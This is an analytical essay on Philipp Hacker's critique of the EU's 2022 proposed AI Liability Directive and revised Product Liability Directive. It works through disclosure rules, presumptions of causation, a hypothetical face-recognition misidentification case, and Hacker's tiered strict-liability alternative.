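# Philipp Hacker's critique of the EU's proposed AI liability directives

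## The two directives proposed in 2022 and the Commission's case for them

*The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), by Philipp Hacker, critiques two laws on compensation for harm from artificial intelligence that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 28 September 2022. The *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make claims over AI easier to prove in national courts. The *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) was meant to replace the 1985 directive that makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, thought both drafts took steps in the right direction but together made a "half-hearted" approach. He argued that, if they were enacted unchanged, liability for AI would rest mainly on court orders to disclose evidence and on narrow presumptions about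 fault, defects and causation.

Hacker posted the paper as a preprint on 25 November 2022, two months after the Commission published its drafts. He revised it five times, last on 28 July 2023, and by then it also dealt with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days after the first version appeared. *Computer Law & Security Review* published the paper in volume 51 in November 2023. The product liability law passed in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

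### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by a person with whom they have no contract can sue under tort law, which differs between member states. Liability is ordinarily based on fault, so the claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care and that the breach caused damage. Under the 1985 product liability directive, a consumer can claim from a manufacturer without proving fault, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The Commission calls this regime strict liability, the legal term for liability without fault, although a claim still fails without proof of a defect.

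An AI system adds a step between a person's actions and the resulting damage, and proof tends to fail at that step. Suppose a recruitment program rejects an applicant before any human sees her file, and she suspects that the developer trained it on skewed data. To win a fault-based claim, she has to show that the data were skewed, that a careful developer would not have used them, and that they led to her rejection. Hacker distinguishes two kinds of opacity that make this hard to prove. Technical opacity arises because it can be close to impossible to explain why a deep learning system gave a certain output. Institutional opacity arises because firms keep their models and data secret. He adds that AI systems can produce outputs their developers did not foresee, which makes it even harder to show that a developer should have known better.

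The Commission also worried that victims may not know whom to sue, because many people are usually involved in building and running an AI system. Finding out costs money up front, and some victims will give up before filing a claim.

### What the drafts borrowed from the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU regulation that sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems according to their risk, was still a draft in 2022. It prohibits a few uses and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, a listed category that includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and products such as medical devices. Suppliers of these systems must meet requirements on training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most other systems are subject to light duties or none.

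The AI Act does not compensate victims. It requires firms to keep records but gives an injured person no right to see them. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to provide that right, and for consistency the Commission took its terms from the Act: "AI system", "high-risk", "provider" (the firm that puts the system on the market under its name) and "user" (whoever operates it, largely equivalent to the "deployer" in the final Act). A claimant's right to documents would therefore depend on whether the system was high-risk under the Act. The 2022 Product Liability proposal did not use the high-risk category, though a breach of the Act's safety requirements could also help a claimant under that proposal.

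### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The draft AI Liability Directive left each country to define fault, damage and causation. It changed only how a claimant could prove her case, by helping her obtain evidence and by allowing rebuttable presumptions, which the court takes as true unless the defendant disproves them.

Article 3 allowed a court to order a provider or user to disclose relevant evidence, but only about a specific high-risk system that the claimant suspected of causing the damage. She could request this before suing if she had first asked the firm and been refused. Either way, she needed enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and it had to take the firm's trade secrets into account, for instance by restricting who could read the documents or attend the hearing. If a firm she was not suing held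 the evidence, she first had to make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

Article 3(5) put pressure on defendants to comply with disclosure orders. If a defendant ignored an order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. The presumption would not apply if the defendant had only refused a request the claimant made before any court was involved.

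Article 4 then helped with causation, but only with part of it. In an AI case the causal chain runs from the defendant's fault to the system's output (or its failure to produce one), and from there to the damage. The court would presume the link between fault and output if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to be the breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
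2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

In the Commission's examples, if an operator breaks a rule about where a system may run and the damage happens outside the permitted area, the fault has probably influenced the output. Failing to file paperwork with an authority would not count in a claim for physical injury. In the rejected applicant's case, if the provider defied an order to disclose evidence about its training data, a court could presume a breach and, if the other conditions held, a link between that breach and her rejection. She would still have to prove that the rejection caused her harm that national law compensates.

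Separate rules then adjusted the presumption to the defendant and the system:

- Against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of five AI Act requirements counted as fault: those on the quality of training data, on transparency, on human oversight, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and on prompt corrective action once something was wrong.
- Against the user of a high-risk system, it was enough to show that the user had not followed the instructions for operating, monitoring or suspending it, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose.
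- For any high-risk system, the presumption fell away if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.
- For a system that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link.
- Against a consumer using AI privately, it applied only if he had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when he was required and able to do so.

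The defendant could always rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The Commission also excluded cases in which the system only advised a person who then made the decision. It reasoned that claimants can trace such damage to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. The draft would not have helped the applicant if a recruiter had read the program's score and then rejected her.

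### The 2022 Product Liability proposal

Whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive was disputed. The new draft settled this by listing software among products in Article 4, and the recitals confirmed that this included AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system would count as a manufacturer, as would a firm that substantially modified a product outside the original manufacturer's control. In the recitals, the Commission exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

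A product was defective if it did not provide "the safety which the public at large is entitled to expect". This is in substance the old test, but the draft added to the circumstances a court must consider, including a product's ability to go on learning after its release, cybersecurity requirements, and the moment at which the manufacturer gave up control. The last of these matters a good deal for AI. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The draft removed this defence where the defect came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update that safety required. The manufacturer could still escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

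Article 8 of the proposed Product Liability Directive let a court order disclosure of evidence once a claimant had presented a plausible case. It was wider than its counterpart in the proposed AI Liability Directive because it covered all products, not just high-risk ones. It was also narrower, because only the defendant could be ordered to disclose evidence and, as worded, only someone who had already brought a claim could request it.

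Article 9 still required the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it eased this burden with several presumptions. The court would presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use (the Commission's example is a glass bottle that explodes). Once a defect was established, the court would presume that it caused the damage if the damage was typical of such a defect.

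Article 9(4), the provision most relevant to AI, would have required courts to presume the defect, the causal link or both where technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. The claimant would still have had to show that the product contributed to the damage, and that it was likely defective or that its defect was a likely cause of the damage. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. Under them, a claimant would not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The defendant could dispute that proof was excessively difficult and rebut any of the presumptions.

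The two drafts were supposed to fit together without overlapping. A person hurt by a badly designed AI product could sue its maker under the product rules, and also the maker or the operator for fault under national law. The rejected job applicant could sue only under national law, since the Commission deliberately kept discrimination and privacy out of the product rules. National law may also compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage.

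| | Proposed AI Liability Directive | 2022 Product Liability proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | National fault-based tort law | EU product liability law |
| Defendants | Anyone at fault, including providers, professional users and consumers | Manufacturers, including software developers; in some cases importers and others in the supply chain |
| Damage covered | Whatever national law compensates, possibly including discrimination and pure economic loss | Death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, suffered by private individuals |
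| Harmonisation | Minimum: states may favour claimants further | Full: states may be neither stricter nor laxer |

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission argued that a person harmed by an AI system should have the same protection as a person harmed in some other way. Under existing law she might have less, because she could not prove what happened inside the system. In the Commission's view, help with evidence would close this gap. The drafts were modest on principle, since a rule that went much further would leave victims of AI better off than victims of a faulty machine. In both proposals the Commission rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof, arguing that it would expose firms to greater liability and might hold back innovation.

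The Commission argued that the directives would give businesses legal certainty. Without new rules, judges faced with an opaque system would adapt the old ones case by case to reach a fair result. Firms could not then predict their exposure, and insurers could not easily price it, especially across 27 legal systems. Small firms without in-house lawyers would suffer most. The AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned initiatives on liability, so national rules looked likely to diverge further. The Commission also cited a 2020 survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, 43% cited liability, making it the most relevant external obstacle.

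That figure shows that firms were worried about liability, but a firm that fears being sued has no obvious reason to welcome a law that makes suing easier. The Commission has to argue that firms mind an unknown risk more than a known one they can insure. This is plausible, but the survey figure does not establish it. An economic study by the consultancy Deloitte was more relevant. It estimated that targeted harmonisation would add 5 to 7% to the production value of the relevant cross-border trade. The Commission used such estimates to derive a gain of roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion in the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

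For the product rules, the Commission expected easier proof and looser limits on claims to raise compensation by between €0.2 million and €43.54 million a year. It expected manufacturers' insurance premiums to rise by €14 million to €29 million. These sums are small for the whole EU, which supports the argument that industry could bear the change. They also suggest that the Commission did not expect many more victims to win. The compensation estimate is imprecise, since the upper figure is more than 200 times the lower one.

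The proposed AI Liability Directive also had to fit into national tort law, which has old traditions that countries are reluctant to change. Fault, for example, means different things in different member states. The Commission left such concepts alone and used rebuttable presumptions, which national courts already know, hoping the new rules would fit in "without friction". It chose minimum harmonisation for the same reason, so that a country that already had strict liability, or already made defendants disprove fault, could keep its rules.

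Finally, the Commission presented the draft as a first stage. It had compared three options: easing the burden of proof; doing that and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile; or easing the burden of proof now and reviewing the case for strict liability later. The staged option scored highest in its assessment. The Commission's main factual premise was that the AI products most able to injure the general public, and so the best candidates for strict liability, were "not yet widely available on the market". It planned to collect data on incidents in the meantime. Waiting to see which harms occur before deciding who pays for them makes sense, though the delay disadvantages victims. Most respondents to the public consultation wanted to go further immediately. By the Commission's own account, every group except the larger businesses preferred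 some strict liability.

### What Parliament had asked for

The European Parliament passed its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Like the Commission, it wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as other victims, and it saw no need to replace the existing liability regimes. But it differed from the Commission in wanting a common regime of strict liability for high-risk systems that act autonomously, under which victims would not have to prove fault.

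The Parliament aimed this at operators, reasoning that whoever runs an AI system controls a risk to other people, much as a car's owner does, and should answer for it. Operators included both the "frontend" operator, who has some control over the system's risks and who benefits from its use, and the "backend" operator, who continuously defines its features and supplies data and support. If a system had several operators, each would be liable to the victim for all the damage and could recover a share from the others. Claims against producers would stay under product liability law.

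The resolution also defined high risk in its own way, since it came half a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. An autonomous system was high risk if it had significant potential to harm one or more people randomly and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. An annex would list all such systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. Hacker notes that for AI outside the list, Parliament's plan would have made defendants disprove fault, a general reversal of the burden of proof that the Commission later declined to propose. Parliament also insisted on a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each country must write into its own law.

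The Commission acknowledged the request for strict liability but deferred the question to a later review of the proposed AI Liability Directive. Member states would have had two years to put the directive into national law, and the review would have been due five years after that, about seven years after the directive entered into force.

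## Hacker's objections to the two proposals

Several of Hacker's objections come from applying the disclosure orders and presumptions in the two proposals to a hypothetical case.

A woman robs a bank, and the security cameras film her without a mask. The bank runs the footage through face recognition software, which reports that one of the bank's clients, Ms Smith, is very likely the robber. That result automatically freezes all her assets at the bank. She misses payments, loses her home and runs up penalties on her credit line. A few weeks later, it turns out that the software was wrong. Its developer, SmartView Ltd., had trained it on images of which only 25% showed women, and both SmartView and the bank knew this.

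Ms Smith wants damages from both firms. Without the drafts, she cannot see the training data, so she cannot show that too few of the images were of women. Even if she could, SmartView might reply that software trained on equal numbers of men and women also makes mistakes and might have made this one.

### Suing the developer for fault

Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, Ms Smith would first ask SmartView for its records and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure. This assumes, as Hacker does, that the software is high-risk under the AI Act. If SmartView defied the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. SmartView would more likely hand over the records, and Ms Smith would then have to pay an expert to find the imbalance and show that it broke the AI Act's rule on representative training data.

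The presumption of causation then helps her a good deal, because SmartView would have to show that the imbalance did not produce the false match, and pay for the experts. Hacker adds that SmartView should not be able to rebut the presumption just by pointing out that all machine learning models make errors, since that defence would be available in every case. The link between the false match and her losses is easy to show because the freeze was automatic.

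The presumption fits this claim because SmartView's mistake came before the output. The European Commission's draft, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022), justifies the presumption on the ground that it is difficult to prove that a particular input caused a particular output. Skewed training data are such an input.

### Suing the bank for fault

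The bank let the software freeze accounts with nobody checking. If SmartView's instructions required human oversight, the bank breached its duties as a user, and the court would presume that this breach influenced the output. But a reviewer sees a match only after the software has produced it, so the bank can rebut the presumption by pointing out that the software would have named Ms Smith even with a reviewer. Ms Smith needs a presumption that a reviewer would have caught the error and stopped the freeze, which the draft does not contain. Hacker finds the same gap in claims against a provider whose design makes proper oversight impossible, and in some claims about missing explanations, since a system may explain its output only after producing it.

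Hacker considers two ways the provision might still work. Earlier oversight might have revealed that the software performed poorly on women, and SmartView might then have corrected it before the robbery. Or a reviewer might have noticed the false match, had the model redesigned immediately and run it again. Hacker thinks both are far-fetched. The second clearly is, but the first is less so for a system in daily use, where a reviewer could see the same kind of error many times.

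Hacker's own facts also suggest a better argument for Ms Smith. She could try to base her claim on the bank's decision to use the software rather than on the missing reviewer. The bank knew about the imbalance and used the software anyway, and without that decision there would have been no output. Hacker accepts this reasoning for consumers. If someone runs a self-driving car in weather it cannot handle, he treats the car's output as a result of that choice, because otherwise the car would not have been there to produce it. Ms Smith would still have to persuade the court that the bank owed her a duty not to use the software. Hacker is therefore right about oversight duties, but some other claims against users might avoid this problem.

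Now suppose that a clerk at the bank had glanced at the match before freezing the accounts. Recital 15 of the draft would exclude this case from the directive because the software only advised the clerk. The think tank cep reads the recital the same way. Ms Smith would lose the directive's help against SmartView as well as against the bank, even though the training data would be just as skewed.

The Commission excluded such cases because it thought causation was as easy to prove in them as it is without AI, which Hacker doubts. To show that the clerk supervised a complex system badly, Ms Smith would need a standard of good supervision, and such standards are lacking. He also worries that people approve whatever a machine recommends, though he concedes that the evidence for this "automation bias" is disputed. His best point is that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems,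 so the more firms obeyed it, the fewer victims the directive would help. Even without a human reviewer, the presumption would not help a claimant like Ms Smith because it covers the wrong step, and if a reviewer had been careless, the directive would not apply.

Recital 15 excludes damage from "a human assessment followed by a human act", but courts might have held that a clerk who approves every match without looking has not assessed anything. EU data protection law has a similar limit in its rule on automated decisions. Hacker notes that data protection authorities look for substantive human involvement, as courts have in recent decisions, including one from Amsterdam about drivers dismissed by Uber. If courts read Recital 15 this way, Ms Smith would still have to prove that the clerk had not really looked at the match.

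As the bank's client, she may also have a claim for breach of contract. The directive would not have affected that claim, because Article 1 covers only "non-contractual fault-based civil law claims" (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*).

### The product liability claim, and what Ms Smith lost

Under the 2022 Product Liability proposal, Ms Smith could sue only SmartView, since the bank merely used the software. Hacker sees several ways for her to establish a defect. The false match makes her claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. If SmartView complied, an expert would probably find the imbalance; if it refused, the court would presume a defect. She could also argue, without seeking the records, that the software obviously malfunctioned because it identified the wrong person. Or she could argue that a deep neural network is too complex for her to prove anything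 about it, and ask the court to presume both defect and causation.

If she used one of the first two arguments, she would still need to link the defect to her losses. Hacker thinks the court would presume this link, because eviction costs and late payment penalties are to be expected when a bank mistakes a client for a robber. The presumption applies once a claimant has "established" a defect. Hacker thinks a presumed defect must count as established, but he notes that another German legal scholar, Gerald Spindler, reads the word more narrowly.

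The argument from obvious malfunction looks weaker than Hacker suggests. An exploding bottle, the Commission's example, has clearly failed, but face recognition software makes some false matches even when it works as well as such software can. Elsewhere in the paper, Hacker argues that courts should judge an AI system by its performance across all the devices that run it, not by a single mistake. By that standard, one false match proves little, and the case would again depend on the training data.

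Hacker concludes that Ms Smith has "several highly promising routes" to recover damages from SmartView. They may well help her prove that the software was defective and caused her losses, but she would recover no money unless the eviction also made her ill or ruined her belongings. The European Commission's draft compensated only losses that follow from death, injury, property damage or lost data. The losses Hacker lists are eviction costs and late payment penalties. The bank froze her money but did not destroy it, and nobody damaged the home she lost, so these are pure economic losses, which the draft did not cover.

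Three pages later Hacker makes the general point, though he does not apply it to Ms Smith. In hiring, credit scoring and insurance pricing, a bad AI system usually costs people money rather than injuring them or damaging their property. He concludes that product liability would remain a "paper tiger" for high-risk AI in the economy. Medical devices are an exception, since their failures injure people. Hacker is therefore wrong about Ms Smith's prospects, but this strengthens his objection, because product liability would not cover her loss even though he invented her case to show how the presumptions work.

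That leaves Ms Smith with the fault-based claim. The European Commission described the proposed AI Liability Directive as covering "any type of damage", and would answer Hacker that the two drafts complement each other. But Recital 10 let each country decide which types of damage give rise to a claim. If her national tort law did not compensate pure economic loss, neither draft would help her.

Hacker shares the worry that liability could become uncontrollably broad, and cites the law professor Gerhard Wagner, who opposes including such losses in product liability. Ms Smith's landlord, for example, may also have lost rent because of the false match, and the landlord's creditors may have had to wait for their money. This is a good reason to limit liability, but a weaker reason to exclude Ms Smith, whom the software itself named.

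### Paying for experts

In most versions of her claim, Ms Smith has to hire an expert. Hacker expects defendants to obey disclosure orders, since a refusal would trigger a presumption against them. They then have an incentive to hand over masses of inconclusive data. Firms write their AI Act records for engineers and regulators, so a claimant's lawyer may not understand them. Ms Smith cannot tell whether the records help her until she has paid someone to analyse them. She also needs some evidence to get a disclosure order. Discrimination law has a similar threshold, which Hacker says often overwhelms claimants.

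Hacker thinks an obvious malfunction is hardest to show in systems that produce scores. Anyone can check a face match against the facts, such as whether Ms Smith was the robber. But there is no "true" credit score or job performance index to compare a prediction with, which is why firms use AI to estimate it, so a rejected borrower would struggle to show that the system had obviously malfunctioned.

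Scoring errors can still be proved without a true score. An expert with access to the model could alter the applicant's sex in her file and see whether the score changes, or check whether the lender entered the wrong income. A lender can compare its scores with what borrowers later repaid, though not for people it turned down. All of these tests require access, and most require an expert. So the lack of a true score mainly strengthens Hacker's point about cost.

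The European Commission's draft partly addressed this problem by letting someone sue on behalf of several injured people when individual claims would cost too much. This could work well for a flaw like SmartView's, because the same software may have misidentified other women, but they would first have to find each other. The Commission could also reply that it only promised victims of AI the same protection as other victims, and that people who sue over complicated machines without AI need experts too. But it had itself warned that victims of AI could face "very high up-front costs" compared with other victims. If so, equal protection required it to address those costs. Shifting the proof of causation to the defendant removes some of them, but the claimant still has to pay to prove the breach.

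### Is product liability really strict?

The European Commission treated product liability as strict and the proposed AI Liability Directive as covering fault-based claims, a contrast Hacker calls largely artificial.

Hacker's argument depends on the type of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one copy of a product departs from the plan, for instance because an interrupted download left out part of the model. Liability for this is strict, meaning that the manufacturer pays even if no amount of care could have prevented the defect. But most AI errors are design defects. If SmartView's model is bad at recognising women, for example, every copy has the same flaw.

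To find a design defective, a court has to ask whether the manufacturer should have chosen another one. American courts use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative's added safety would have outweighed its lost usefulness and any extra cost. According to Hacker, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made a similar analysis part of the test in a 2009 case about airbags. A manufacturer that fails this test chose a design it should not have chosen, so Hacker concludes that proving a design defect also proves a breach of duty.

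He means an objective breach, which requires neither intent nor negligence, so some difference remains. Ms Smith would have to show only that SmartView could reasonably have built something safer, not that anyone there was to blame. Where a court presumes a defect from an obvious malfunction, the claimant may win without identifying any breach. Hacker therefore overstates the point when he calls the contrast "fictional".

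Hacker is more convincing when he argues that if both claims depend on whether the training data were good enough, claimants need the same help with both. The 2022 Product Liability proposal offered several ways to have a defect presumed, but the proposed AI Liability Directive offered only one way to have a breach presumed. Ms Smith would get the weaker help because her losses were financial, even though that has nothing to do with how hard they are to prove.

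### Risk to society and risk to individuals

Much of the help that the proposed AI Liability Directive offered claimants depended on whether the AI Act classed a system as high-risk. Hacker argues that the Act's list of high-risk systems was made for a different purpose. The Act gives individuals no rights, and he takes it to address risk to society as a whole, whereas liability law has to deal with harm to particular people.

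Hacker imagines a society of one million people in which an AI application stands to harm five of them significantly. If each of the five would lose €200,000, the total is €1 million, or one euro per inhabitant, and a regulator might reasonably leave the application off its list. But by the time one of the five sues, the harm has happened, and how much help she needs to prove her case depends on how opaque the system is, not on how unlikely the harm was beforehand.

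The European Commission defended limiting disclosure orders to high-risk systems as proportionate. The AI Act does not make firms keep detailed records on lower-risk systems, and the Commission did not want liability law to impose that burden indirectly. But the draft only covered evidence that a firm already had, so extending it to lower-risk systems would not have made firms create new records.

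Hacker also says that the restriction is "futile", because the 2022 Product Liability proposal allowed disclosure for all products anyway. This is true when someone sues a developer whose product injured them, but the restriction would have mattered a great deal to anyone who had only lost money or who wanted to sue the firm that used the system.

Some of Hacker's real examples fit his argument better than others. He names autonomous vehicles, emotion recognition and insurance pricing, though the draft AI Act covered pricing only for life and health insurance. An insurance model that badly overcharges a few people is close to his imagined case, but autonomous vehicles are a different problem. As he says in a footnote, the draft AI Act classed them as high-risk but exempted them from its core duties, so the liability draft's references to those duties did not work. The drafters may have overlooked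 this. The European Commission also notes that in most member states victims can already claim against a vehicle's owner without proving fault. Hacker answers that manufacturers control the risks of autonomous driving, so they should bear the cost instead of car insurers.

He thinks the list could also end up too broad. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the high-risk rules to cover general-purpose AI that could be used for a high-risk purpose, with limited exceptions. Almost any general-purpose model could be used that way, so its provider would have faced the stricter liability rules even if nearly everyone used it for harmless things.

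### Two directives or one regulation

Hacker's broadest objection is that the proposals are directives, which member states tend to implement differently. He points to data protection, where the EU replaced a directive with a regulation, the GDPR, partly for this reason. He uses the Commission's own complaint about 27 legal systems to argue for one set of rules.

The drafts also differed for no obvious reason. Only the proposed AI Liability Directive let courts order a firm to preserve evidence. It was also the only one that let a victim ask for evidence before suing, so under the other draft she might have to pay court fees before she knew whether she had a case. Victims might also pick the wrong law, since some firms advertise ordinary software as AI.

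The Commission's wish to fit in with national tort law does not explain why the two directives should have different rules on evidence. Lawmakers could have aligned those rules without merging the directives.

A single regulation would make the law more uniform, but only if it also defined fault, causation and damage. Otherwise courts would apply the same text to different national concepts. Hacker would accept this and have EU rules replace national liability law for products, though he concedes that most member states are too attached to their own law to agree soon. Minimum harmonisation would have let Germany keep, for example, its presumption that a driver was at fault. A fully harmonising regulation would override such rules wherever it applied, so some victims could lose out if the EU rule were less generous.

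## Hacker's alternative and the objections to it

Hacker ends his paper with a list of 51 recommendations. The first 30 would mostly repair the two drafts. For example, a claimant seeking a disclosure order would need to show only that she suffered damage and that an AI system was involved, unless she competed with the defendant. The defendant would have to hand over its records in a form her lawyer could understand. If a firm publicly said it used AI, she could sue it under the AI rules even if the statement was false.

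The other 21 recommendations mainly set out a different scheme, which Hacker presents as a sketch. Under it, how much a victim had to prove would depend on the AI system and the defendant.

### The levels of liability

| System or defendant | What the victim would have to prove |
|---|---|
| AI that the AI Act prohibits | Damage and causation |
| High-risk AI that should harm nobody, such as self-driving cars and medical AI | Damage and causation |
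| High-risk AI that must disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Damage; the court presumes a defect or breach of duty, and causation |
| AI that is not high-risk | Damage, with the same presumptions |
| Small and medium-sized firms, in a product's first three years on the market | Damage, with the same presumptions |
| Consumers who use AI | Fault and damage, with a limited presumption of causation |

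Hacker calls the rule in the first two rows "truly strict" liability, because the victim need not prove a defect either. It would apply to manufacturers and professional users, and to all users of prohibited AI. They could escape liability only in cases of force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. A cap would limit what they owe so that they could buy insurance. At every level, a defendant could raise the victim's own carelessness.

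The exception for small firms would apply even to high-risk products, so an injured pedestrian's chances of compensation could depend on how long the car had been on sale. Hacker acknowledges that the exception amounts to a subsidy. The victim bears its cost when a small firm rebuts the presumptions. He also proposes subsidising small firms' insurance premiums, which would help the same firms without leaving the victim uncompensated.

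Hacker himself distinguishes the second row from the third. He calls a self-driving car an illegitimate-harm model because it would not hit anyone if it worked perfectly. Credit scoring is a legitimate-harm model because even a perfect system would reject people who were not going to repay. Truly strict liability would make the lender compensate those people for a correct decision, so Hacker lets the lender show that its system worked properly and that the refusal was justified.

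He also suggests a number. A system would count as a legitimate-harm model if, in a given use, more than about 20% of its outputs would harm people even when its predictions were perfect. (The sentence in the July 2023 working paper has "illegitimate harm models" here, but his definition and examples require "legitimate".)

The threshold gives odd results. Suppose two lenders have perfect models, and one rejects 30% of its applicants while the other rejects 10%. Only the first is above the threshold. The second would have to compensate everyone it rejected, although it made no mistakes and rejected a smaller share of its applicants. The result also depends on what a court counts as an output. When Ms Smith's bank searches for a robber, nearly all its comparisons end in a harmless "no match", but every correct match leads to a frozen account.

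Hacker offers 20% only as an example, and the distinction works better without it. A court could ask whether a system has to disadvantage some people to serve its purpose. It would have to ask this about each use, not each industry. Hacker puts medical AI on the illegitimate side, but a program that ranks patients for scarce donor organs has to rank some of them below others.

### A car, a credit score and a recruitment chatbot

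Under Hacker's proposal, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi would have to prove only that it hit her and what injuries she suffered. She could sue the manufacturer or the taxi company, and neither could avoid liability by showing that no better software existed. A private owner of a self-driving car would be liable only if at fault.

Under Hacker's alternative, courts would presume that the scoring system that rejected a borrower was defective, or that the lender had breached its duty, and that this caused her loss. The lender could rebut these presumptions by disclosing its training data and fairness measurements and explaining how they applied to her. Hacker argues that this adds no burden because the AI Act and the GDPR already require the information. He also expects this approach to replace long disputes over disclosure, since the lender would need the records to rebut the presumptions.

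Hacker is right about high-risk systems, at least on record-keeping. But the presumptions also cover lower-risk AI, for which the AI Act requires no such records. Developers would have to start keeping them to defend themselves, which is the indirect burden the Commission wanted to avoid. Lenders and employers also reject many people, each of whom could sue and rely on the presumptions. A defendant could reuse its general documents in every case but would have to explain each decision separately.

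Ms Smith would do much better under this scheme than under the drafts. The bank intends to freeze a real robber's account, so its software is probably a legitimate-harm model. SmartView and the bank would have to show that the software and its use were sound, which would be hard because they knew the training data was skewed. Hacker also proposes that the law cover pure economic loss from high-risk systems, so Ms Smith could recover her eviction costs.

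Many chatbots run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that other firms adapt to their own uses. One model might be part of 1,000 applications, only one of which is high-risk. Hacker argues that treating the whole model as high-risk could make liability too expensive for its developer. He would apply the high-risk rules only to claims arising from the high-risk use.

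Hacker proposes making the firms that develop, fine-tune and use an AI system jointly liable. He takes the idea from Article 26 of the GDPR, which covers organisations that jointly control personal data. If an employer used a chatbot to screen job applicants, a rejected applicant could claim the full amount from the employer, the developer of the foundation model or any firm that fine-tuned it. The firms would agree among themselves who was responsible for which AI Act duties. If the developer had taken responsibility for the quality of the training data and the data were skewed, the employer could pay the applicant and then recover the money from the developer.

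But Hacker contradicts himself about recruitment. He classes it as a legitimate-harm use, then two pages later gives it as his example of truly strict liability for foundation models. If a court followed the example, an employer that used a chatbot would have to compensate even unqualified applicants, while one that used an older scoring program could defend its decision. The presumptions fit his reasoning better and would let the firms share liability just as well.

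Joint liability means the applicant need not identify which firm made the mistake. But it can also make the developer liable for uses it may not know about, and a small recruitment firm has little power to negotiate with a company like OpenAI over who bears which duty. In a study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) also favours strict liability for high-risk systems but would hold a single operator responsible. That would be simpler to insure, but the victim would depend on one firm's ability to pay.

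### When an AI system is defective

Where the scheme relies on presumptions, defendants need to know what counts as a defect. Hacker starts from a 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot drove into a truck it had mistaken for a distant bridge, killing the passenger. Some legal scholars would find a defect whenever an average human would have avoided the mistake. Hacker objects that a car might make one mistake that humans never make and still cut accidents by 90%. He would judge the model by its record across all the cars that use it.

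Under Hacker's proposal, a technical standard, where one exists, would normally settle whether an AI system is defective. Otherwise, the court would presume a defect if the system performed worse than humans on average. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing that people were better off with the system than without it, and that no reasonable alternative design was available. A weak diagnostic program might pass if it only advised doctors, or if it reached patients who would otherwise get no diagnosis. Hacker suggests randomised trials as evidence. A hospital could not justify mediocre AI by pointing to a staff shortage if it could realistically have hired more people.

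A system that outperformed humans could still be defective, since manufacturers would otherwise have no reason under liability law to improve it further. They would have to adopt any reasonable alternative design and warn about the remaining errors, and the product would have to be useful to society overall. A competitor's better product would not be enough to prove a defect, because then only the market leader would be safe from liability.

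An invented example shows how this differs from strict liability. Suppose a cancer detector scans 10,000 people with tumours and misses 500, where doctors would have missed 1,000. Each miss does €100,000 of harm, and the manufacturer could have cut the misses to 300 by spending €2 million on more varied training scans. That would have prevented €20 million of harm, so the detector is defective even though it misses half as many tumours as doctors. If the redesign had cost €30 million, the detector would not be defective, and none of the 500 patients would receive compensation.

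Even if the model was defective, the redesign would have helped only 200 of the 500 patients. If someone had built the redesigned model, an expert could run it on the old scans to identify those 200. If no one had built it, the presumption of causation could let all 500 recover damages.

Under truly strict liability, the cost of a redesign would not matter, and all 500 patients could claim if the detector caused their harm. Whether it did depends on whether it is compared with a perfect detector or with doctors. A perfect detector would have found all 500 tumours, but doctors would have missed some, and the patients with those tumours lost nothing by relying on the detector. Hacker does not settle which comparison applies, but his definition of legitimate harm refers to perfect predictions, which suggests that all 500 should be compensated.

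Hacker developed the defect test mainly with cars and medical diagnosis in mind, but his scheme would usually make manufacturers in both fields liable even without a defect. The test would matter more for credit scoring and recruitment, where it is harder to apply because nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans or performed well in the job. The test is therefore more useful as an amendment to product liability law than as part of his full scheme.

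### The case for strict liability, and two objections

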